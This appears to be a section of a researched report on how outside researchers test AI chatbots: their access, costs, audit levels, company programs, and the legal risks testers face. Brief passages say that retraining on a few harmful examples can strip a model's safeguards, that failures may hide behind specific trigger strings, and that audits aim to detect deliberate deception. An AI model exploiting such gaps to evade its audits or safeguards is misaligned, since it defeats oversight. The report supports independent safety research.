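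Journalists still have reason to cover such studies. In a West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 American adults, one in four said they used chatbots for health information, and 14% of those users said AI advice had led them to skip seeing a medical provider. Even a crude warning could help this group if it sends them to a doctor, though it could also put them off a newer chatbot that would have given good advice. Researchers could measure which happens by showing some users an exaggerated report, others an accurate one and the rest none, then comparing what they do with their next health question.

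A vague warning puts less pressure on companies, because a reader who learns that "AI" fails half the time cannot switch to a better product. More accurate reporting is possible even long after a test. In late June 2026, the Irish Times named all five chatbots in the summary line of Houston (2026), *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, and reported that a fifth of their answers "in test were ‘highly problematic’". It still left out the date of the test.

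## What access do university researchers have, and who decides?

Most university researchers who test chatbots have the same access as any paying customer. They can see a chatbot's answers, but the company decides how fast they can test, which models they can reach, and whether they see its records. Press reports often leave out a chatbot's version and settings, but the researchers may not have known them either.

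### What an outsider can get

| What a tester might want | With an ordinary account | With special permission |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through the API | Yes, for a fee | Sometimes free |
| Answers through the chat interface | Yes, but slowly if typed by hand | Free accounts for some academics |
| Faster testing | Default rate limits | Higher limits on request |
| Hidden instructions and filters | Mostly just their effects | Some auditors can have filters switched off |
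| Usage logs | No | Summaries, but not conversations |
| The model's internals | Only for open-weight models | Rarely |
| Unreleased models | No | Mainly governments and selected partners |

Anyone can open an API account with Anthropic without contacting the company first, but each account has a limit on how many requests it can send. In June 2026, Google's documentation added caps that depend on a customer's billing history, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). A university lab with a new account may therefore have to test more slowly than an established business. A slow test is also less reliable, because the company may update the chatbot before the test ends.

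Open-weight models let researchers examine the internals without asking anyone, but not the filters and hidden instructions of the company's own chatbot.

### What a study costs

Money is a fairly small obstacle for tests that use short questions. Companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic launched Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the six models in the Stanford news test, in 2025 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, plus $10 per 1,000 web searches. Suppose each of the 2,100 questions made the model search once, read 15,000 tokens and write 500. The bill would be:

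- Reading: 2,100 × 15,000 × $3/1,000,000 = $94.50
- Writing: 2,100 × 500 × $15/1,000,000 = $15.75
- Searching: 2,100 × $0.01 = $21.00

That comes to about $131, or $790 for six models at the same price. Paying a research assistant $25 an hour for the 210 hours of pasting questions into websites by hand would cost $5,250.

Studies of delusion or emotional dependence need long conversations, which cost more because the model has to process the whole exchange again before each reply. If a simulated user sends 50 messages of 100 tokens each and gets replies of 400 tokens, the model processes about 618,000 tokens of input. At the same prices, the conversation costs about $2.15, and a thousand cost more than $2,000, though discounts for repeated text could reduce that.

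### What answers alone can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the numbers it learned in training, and lets the tester retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's records, such as training data, documentation and the results of its own tests.

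Black-box access is enough for researchers to prove that a chatbot can do something, such as encourage a user to stop taking medication. They can also measure how often it fails on a defined set of prompts and compare that rate with a competitor's. The ranking in the delusion study required only black-box access.

Showing that a chatbot never fails is much harder. If a chatbot passes all n randomly chosen prompts, the highest failure rate p plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, the chatbot would fail about 10,000 times if users sent 10 million similar messages.

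Some failures are also too unusual to find with random prompts, such as a model misbehaving only when a prompt contains a particular string of words. With white-box access, a tester can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model toward a bad answer. Casper and colleagues point out that retraining a model on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety measures. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

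A black-box tester also can't separate the parts of a product. The McGill researchers, for example, couldn't tell why ChatGPT complied with fewer harmful requests in its app than through the API. Asking the chatbot wouldn't have shown why, because Casper and colleagues report that models' explanations tend not to match how they reached an answer. Without knowing the cause, researchers can offer engineers little more than a list of bad answers to train against, and that training may leave the underlying fault in place.

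Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in deeper audits, while companies have the opposite interest. When Google lobbied the EU over its AI law in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Testing inputs and outputs is often the right method for a public comparison of products, though, because it examines the answers users see.

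### Four levels of inside access

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors took the argument further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wanted auditors to examine whole companies, because a test of one well-behaved product can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the same company. Their four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What auditors would have | Feasible in January 2026? |
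|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, control over some filters, some internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to the internals of all models, and authority to investigate any concern | No |
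| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of the systems, hardware and management to detect deliberate deception | No |

Researchers running an ordinary university benchmark have less than level 1 access. A level 1 auditor could switch off a filter and see whether ChatGPT's app became less safe. At level 2, auditors could build a statistical profile of a model's answers and check that the company had deployed the model they had audited. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders currently have no way to verify this.

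Incident records and staff interviews might also reveal what a company knew about a failure before release, which prompts can't.

Most of the proposal has not yet been put into practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at level 1. Much of the case for more auditing rests on comparisons with other industries, including finance, where paid auditors failed badly at Enron and Wirecard. Some co-authors work for organizations that could win auditing business if companies adopted the plan.

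### Why stay outside?

A researcher without special access doesn't sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company can't choose the questions or block the paper. Invited evaluators may have less freedom. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies usually grant inside access through confidential contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Outsiders can also give every company's chatbot the same test, which a fair ranking requires. An auditor with inside access at Anthropic may get nothing comparable from Google. Researchers could get some of the advantages of both approaches by publishing a black-box comparison first and then asking for inside access to explain the results. The scores would already be public, so a contract signed at that point could restrict only the explanation.

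Staying outside doesn't free researchers from the company entirely. It can still close their accounts, and some companies' contracts restrict benchmarking.

### What the companies' research programs offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have programs that help academics pay for API use. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits. The credits support work on fairness, misuse and other risks, but only with models that are already public. By the calculation above, $1,000 would easily cover the cost of testing OpenAI's models in a study like the Stanford news test, but not a thousand long conversations.

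The credits can also arrive too late. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A researcher who applies just after a review could wait about four and a half months, longer than the delusion study took from test to publication.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* doesn't require researchers who receive credits to get the company's approval before publishing. The company welcomes research that exposes weaknesses in its models and asks researchers to report safety and security problems through a separate channel. But grant holders must still obey the usage policies, and anyone whose account is suspended over safety research has to appeal through the ordinary help center. Suspension is a serious risk for researchers who deliberately ask the models for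 harmful content.

Anthropic has offered free credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), but the program excludes nonpublic and experimental models. According to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries can apply for credits and higher rate limits through the Gemini Academic Program. Google was still offering the program in June 2026, according to a copy of its page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

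Companies can be much more generous to scientists who use AI than to those who test it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models through 2027 to support scientific and mathematical discovery. Each academic could invite four collaborators (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per scientific project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Such accounts might help testers, but they may not provide the same model or settings that free users get.

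### Who can see how people use chatbots?

A benchmark measures how often a chatbot fails on certain prompts, but not how often users send them. Suppose chatbot A fails on 10% of messages from users with delusions and chatbot B on 5%. If B receives three times as many of these messages, it produces 50% more failures despite its better score. Only the companies have the logs needed to find this out. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* points out that public collections of conversations lean toward casual use. The analyses that companies publish are often limited to questions the companies chose.

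In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. The researchers used a tool that summarizes conversations, and never saw the raw data. Anthropic could review the results only for user privacy, information that might help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings the company disliked. Disputes over accuracy could still give Anthropic some influence, particularly because nobody outside the company could check the original conversations.

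OpenAI's terms are stricter. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for studies of AI's economic effects, offering each project $25,000, another $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers control the design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and publish through an agreed review process, in which the company checks for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". That phrase is vague enough to cover a request to soften an embarrassing result. The suggested topics include jobs, schools and small businesses, but not how often ChatGPT gives bad answers.

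Either program could help a researcher estimate how common a type of conversation is, but the company chooses the projects and the data, so neither program gives university testers a right to that information.

### Restricted models and redirected questions

Researchers can't buy access to some of the strongest systems. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A university medical lab might qualify, but a psychology department that studies delusions probably wouldn't. There are good reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from the public, but the restriction means outside benchmarks of Fable can't show how Mythos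 behaves for its approved users.

Governments may see new models before anyone else outside the company. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Public comparison of chatbots is not among the stated purposes, and university testers generally have to wait for the public release.

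Safeguards can also change what a benchmark measures. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If a share r of the test questions goes to the weaker model, the overall score is:

score = (1 − r) × stronger model's score + r × weaker model's score

Suppose the stronger model would get 90% of a set of biology questions right and the weaker one 70%, whichever questions each received. If the safeguard sends 40% of the questions to the weaker model, the product scores 82%. If the company then loosens the safeguard so that it sends only 10%, the score rises to 88%, even though neither model has improved.

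The problem is worse for safety tests, because they contain many of the sensitive prompts most likely to trigger a redirect to the weaker model. Such a test might mainly measure the safeguard and the weaker model. The results would still fairly describe what users get, but researchers would be wrong to attribute them to the stronger model. If the company labels each answer with the model that wrote it, researchers can report each model's results separately, but without labels they have to guess which model wrote which answer.

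### When a model disappears

A company can also end a study by withdrawing the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, three days' notice that it would shut off access. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Without access, other scientists could not have repeated that work. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher program. That saved some studies, but anyone who wanted to check them needed OpenAI's approval.

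Governments can force a withdrawal too. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some organizations kept access to an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, while others in the same program lost it. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter, so a researcher who was halfway through a test in June could not have finished it on the same product. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order by nationality, it would have shut out researchers at every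 foreign university and many graduate students at American ones.

### A legal right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes part of the decision away from the company. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require a very large online platform or search engine to give them data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and publish the results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it can't refuse outright. A separate provision gives qualified researchers access to data already public on the service.

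The right covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and only services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Those services include Bing and Google Search, and the Commission has already used the law to question Microsoft about generative AI in Bing. Researchers therefore have a good argument for requesting data about AI answers built into those search engines. Article 40 covers a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates it, so CCDH's campaign to have the largest chatbots treated as very large search engines matters to university testers.

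Article 40 would complement a benchmark well. Researchers could use it to ask how many people had seen a certain kind of AI summary about an election, then test how often such summaries were wrong. It wouldn't entitle them to test unreleased models or retrain existing ones.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

In the US, six companies have promised to give access to outside auditors they choose themselves. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the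 auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

None of the five commitments Stan lists gives universities a role or requires an auditor to publish anything. A company could hire academics, but they would be working for the company they were assessing. The planned controls also focus on keeping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which has little to do with whether a chatbot misreports the news or encourages a delusion. Even a good audit of those controls would leave an academic comparison of chatbots just as necessary.

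People also disagree about who counts as a trustworthy auditor. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor wants rules for the profession, partly so that careless competitors can't undercut those who do the work properly. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but a company that can choose any auditor does have a reason to choose a lenient one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

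In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations set out their own terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include many professors, as well as Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. They want evaluators embedded in a company to have the same access as its senior risk staff, full editorial control, and no payment that depends on the findings. The company could ask for temporary redactions on limited grounds, such as privacy or security, but could not suppress a result because it was unflattering. Some signatories run organizations that might be hired under these terms. However, they also ask companies to give independent researchers broader access, and describe embedded evaluators as an addition to that access, not a replacement.

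## What legal risks do researchers run, and what protects them?

A university researcher who tests a chatbot without the company's help still has a contract with the company, because opening an account means accepting its terms of service. If the researcher breaks those terms, the company can close the account without going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract, or claim that the researcher broke a law on computer misuse, copyright or defamation. In the disputes described below, testers lost access more often than they lost in court. But defending against even a weak lawsuit takes time and money, and a university may decide not to do the study to avoid that risk.

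### Contracts that restrict testing

Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine companies that sell API access and concluded that six restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly. As of May 2026, its terms forbade using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader wording about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The other three companies, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, have no such restriction.

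One of the six bans is clear and the other five are doubtful. A psychology department that publishes scores isn't building a rival to ChatGPT, so a clause about competing products would be a weak basis for a claim against it. This is less clear when some authors work for an AI company, as two did in the Stanford news test. Cohere's clause, read literally, covers universities too, although Cohere is otherwise among the most open of the nine about its own products, with 63% of the disclosure points available to it.

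Many researchers use open-weight models through a hosting company, so they may also have to check that company's terms. Facchini used DeepSeek's models through Together AI, whose terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

In July 2025 Anthropic used a competing-product clause to cut off a competitor, OpenAI, from Claude. Abraham and Bucknall point out that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but Anthropic also told WIRED that OpenAI could keep API access for benchmarking and safety tests, as is normal in the industry. The case is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would use the clause against academics who publish scores.

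Software companies have restricted benchmarks for decades. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published database tests in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmark results to its license, and programmers still call such terms "DeWitt clauses". These clauses are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a similar clause because the wording was deceptive. The Consumer Review Fairness Act, a federal law passed in 2016, also voids terms in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The law protects publication more clearly than it protects the testing methods, and a university that holds the account in its own name may not count as an individual.

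Usage policies create a different problem for safety studies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these policies generally prohibit prompts that draw out undesirable answers, even legal ones. A study of harmful content, like McGill's, may require prompts that the policy forbids, and breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service.

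### Can a company claim damages for a bad score?

A court that finds a breach of contract normally awards compensation for the loss the breach caused. A benchmark causes little direct loss, because the company's chatbot has answered some thousands of prompts and the researchers have paid for them. Any large loss comes later, when customers read the results and leave, so a company would want to claim for damage to its reputation.

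X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued CCDH, a campaign group that later tested chatbots on violence, in 2023 over its reports on hate speech and disinformation on the network. X Corp. said that CCDH had broken the terms of service by scraping (collecting posts with software), and it sought compensation for advertising it had lost after the reports came out. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on March 25, 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024).

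The case matters to chatbot testers because truth is a defense to defamation but not to breach of contract. If X's argument succeeded, a company could accept that every score in a study was correct and still seek damages for lost customers because the testing method broke its terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, and several civil-liberties groups told the court that companies should not be able to punish criticism in this way. For the appeal, EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, argued more broadly that California law voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest, so X could not enforce its scraping ban against this kind of research.

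The appeal seems to be going badly for X. At the hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH and a second nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The appeal appears to be still pending, and judges' questions don't always predict their decision. A narrow ruling for CCDH on damages would remove most of the financial threat to researchers, but companies could still close researchers' accounts. A ruling that accepted EFF's broader argument would give researchers more protection.

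### Computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under the act if a violation costs it at least $5,000 in a year. It was long unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorized access. If it did, a researcher who lied on a sign-up form might be committing a federal crime.

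Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, went to court over whether breaking a website's terms for research is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs to test whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They would mark each profile and job as not real, but the websites' terms still forbade it. They had funding, and their university's ethics board had approved the work. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing students to prosecution, and a Justice Department official would not rule it out. In March 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It dismissed the case as moot because the researchers no longer risked prosecution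 under that law. The ACLU of DC, which was on the winning side, warns on its *Sandvig v. Barr* page that this was just one judge's opinion.

A year later, the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gave researchers firmer support. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. On Lawfare's reading, the CFAA is a law against trespass, so a user violates it by bypassing a barrier to access. Under that reading, a researcher who pays for an account and then sends a prompt the terms of service forbid has broken an agreement but has not trespassed.

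The risk rises once the company has told the researcher to stop. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it remains uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter or a term of service can make access unauthorized, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after receiving such a letter. That ruling came before Van Buren and involved a business promoting itself, but a researcher whose account has been closed should probably see a lawyer before opening another.

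The newest decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), concerns AI agents. Perplexity's web browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity and won an order against it in March 2026. On August 4 the appeals court canceled the order, reasoning that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

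This is only mildly reassuring for researchers who use software to operate a chatbot's website, as Wang and colleagues did. The judges repeated that the CFAA is meant to stop hacking, and thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to criminalize using a shopping assistant. But on the court's reasoning, researchers would be in the position of the user, who does have "access", and the court did not rule on whether the users had authorization. It also did not decide what counts toward the $5,000. Amazon had counted the hours its staff spent building tools to block the assistant, and an AI company might try to count the hours its engineers spent investigating a test.

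A footnote to the decision says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The data company hiQ Labs won a CFAA appeal in 2022 over its scraping of LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors in its guidelines that "good-faith security research should not be charged". But the guidelines define this research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability, and a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion doesn't obviously have one. The guidelines also don't prevent a company from suing, and states have their own computer-misuse laws.

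### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the government grants temporary exemptions, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one to cover tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy, including research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing answers. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling such research, but the Office turned the request down. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the Office, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office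 Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office says that the refusal was not a judgment on the research.

The refusal probably had little effect on ordinary benchmarking. Someone who types questions into a chatbot through a normal account isn't obviously bypassing a technical block, and no copyright exemption could have stopped a company from closing that account. The uncertainty matters more to a researcher who does bypass one, for example to reach a model's protected files. The current exemptions took effect on October 28, 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024), so on the usual schedule the next set is due in the fall of 2027.

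### Defamation and product disparagement

A company that sues for defamation in the US must show that the study made a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. A well-known company must usually also show that the researchers knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Product disparagement is a similar claim about the quality of goods, and it usually requires proof of a specific financial loss. Companies have brought such claims against product testers, including Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*.

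An honest mistake is seldom enough to make researchers liable. If xAI sued over the inflated Grok figure in the BMJ Open press release, an American court would ask whether the publisher had reason to doubt it. Researchers run a greater risk if they keep publishing an error after somebody points it out. Keeping every prompt and answer helps them check complaints quickly and show how they reached a score. Opinions based on disclosed facts, such as "this chatbot is unsafe for teenagers", are also much safer than a wrong number.

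Many states have laws that let defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on public issues, and often recover their legal fees. The judge in CCDH's case applied California's law. The laws vary by state, so a researcher's protection may depend on where the company sues.

### The UK and the EU

A company may also sue abroad. X is suing Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. A California judge had ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Although this case involves a watchdog and a social network, an AI company could try the same tactic against a university whose paper people read in Dublin or London.

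Irish and English law put more of the burden on the publisher, who generally has to prove that a damaging statement is true. English law has been easier on publishers since 2013. A company must now show serious financial loss, and publishers can defend a statement that they reasonably believed to be in the public interest. Peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals have special protection unless the authors acted with malice. A chatbot study in BMJ Open therefore has more legal protection than the same study posted as a preprint. Many researchers will not have considered this reason to choose the slower route of peer review.

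A 2010 US statute bars American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards, but this does little to help researchers who live in Europe. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to let courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border lawsuits against people who speak on public matters, and it names academics among those it is meant to protect.

European law is more favorable to testing, at least on paper. Under the EU's software directive, a person with the right to use a copy of a program may study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take that right away. This might help someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, if a court treats the model as a program. ChatGPT users never receive a copy, so the rule is much harder to apply to the products most people use. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right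 to data, but it doesn't override a chatbot's terms of service. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorized access a crime, with no defense for public-interest research.

### What has happened to testers

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook had told the researchers the previous fall to stop. It cited its terms and a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent good-faith research, but the researchers still lost their accounts and the access that their other Facebook projects depended on.

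The best-known case from generative AI involves the image generator Midjourney. Around the end of 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that it would produce near copies of frames from well-known movies. Midjourney closed his account. He then published the results with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, and later co-wrote the safe harbor proposal with 22 others. Longpre and colleagues cite this case when they say that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

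Governments can act against testers too. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of CCDH and a permanent resident of the United States. Ahmed sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The accusation against him concerned social media, but CCDH had by then also tested ChatGPT. Many graduate students in American AI labs are foreign nationals, and they have less protection than a permanent resident.

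| Dispute | Was the tester an academic? | Was the product a chatbot? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvig v. Barr | Yes | No, hiring websites | Court found the planned tests were not a crime |
| NYU Ad Observatory | Yes | No, social network | Facebook closed the accounts |
| X Corp. v. CCDH | No, campaign group | No, social network | Judge dismissed the suit; X appealed |
| Midjourney | No, though an academic was co-author | No, image generator | Midjourney closed the account |
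| Anthropic and OpenAI | No, competitor | Yes | Anthropic withdrew access |
| US visa bans | No, campaigners and a former EU official | No, mainly social networks | Judge temporarily protected Ahmed |

None of these disputes involves an AI company suing a university over a benchmark. The nearest precedents come from social media, where companies can argue that they are protecting privacy because scraping can expose other users' posts. Chatbot companies mostly can't make that argument, since a researcher who asks a chatbot invented questions collects nobody's data.

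Chatbot companies also have more control than social media companies over who can study their products. Longpre and colleagues point out that anyone can read many social media posts, but a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, and the leading products require an account. A researcher who loses an account may therefore be unable to continue studying a chatbot, while a social media researcher may still be able to study public posts.

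### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues argue that the fear of losing access distorts research. Some researchers wait until somebody else has tried a type of test without being punished. Others choose milder prompts than the risk warrants, or share their worst findings only with friends. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is. A survey asking researchers which studies they had dropped, and why, would be better evidence. The many critical studies published by universities show that the fear doesn't stop everyone.

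One proposed remedy is a safe harbor that companies would adopt voluntarily, made up of a legal promise and a technical one. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. It would go further than the usual protection for security research, because it would cover research into any unwanted behavior that the usage policy normally forbids users to provoke. The technical promise is not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts for this work. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing the account.

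Companies worry that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for legal protection, because a company can decide afterward whether someone acted in good faith, and it keeps all its legal options against anyone who did not. Technical protection is harder, because the company has to leave an account open while its owner is asking for, say, instructions for making a weapon.

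Asking people whether they are researchers would not work without checking their answers. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for dangerous requests, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If 5% of the other 9,900 owners falsely claim to be researchers, the company receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones, so only about 17% of the claims are true. If a university office then checks each claim and approves 95 of the researchers and 1% of the liars, or about 5 people, about 95% of the approved accounts belong to researchers.

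Longpre and colleagues propose that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or else give suspended researchers an open and fair way to appeal. Delegating the choice would reduce favoritism. They report a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its researcher program, and a company that picks its own testers may prefer friendly ones. But a university office could have biases too, and an independent researcher like Southen might find it harder to get approval than a professor would.

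OpenAI's researcher program lacks the technical protection, since grant holders can still have their accounts suspended. Abraham and Bucknall don't want to depend on companies' goodwill, so they call for regulators to create the safe harbor. It would protect good-faith benchmarking for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the company within a fixed period. Such a rule could override a clause like Cohere's, which another company's voluntary promise cannot do. The condition about commercial aims would need care because it could exclude NewsGuard and other businesses that have supplied some of the fastest tests of chatbots.

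### Reporting flaws

In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows from how software companies handle security bugs. It proposes a standard form for reporting an AI flaw, so that a company can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. Companies would run reporting programs that cover more than security and protect the people who submit reports. A shared center would pass each report to everyone affected, because a prompt that breaks one company's chatbot often works on others.

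A shared record of reports and replies would also show which companies had ignored reports, as OpenAI ignored nearly all of CCDH's. Benchmark results fit the scheme less neatly than a single dangerous bug does. If a chatbot is ten points less accurate in Hindi, there is no single prompt to fix, so researchers would have to report a sample of failures along with the score.

### What the EU Code of Practice promises

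The EU has already obtained a version of the safe harbor from several companies. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show voluntarily that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models after release, including the version with the fewest safety measures, if there is one, and the model's written reasoning.

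The signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model and publishing what they find. These two protections closely match the two halves of the 2024 proposal. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. That delay is tolerable for a university that took four months to publish its last study, but it could stop a broadcaster from publishing its tests of answers about next week's election until after the vote.

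OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

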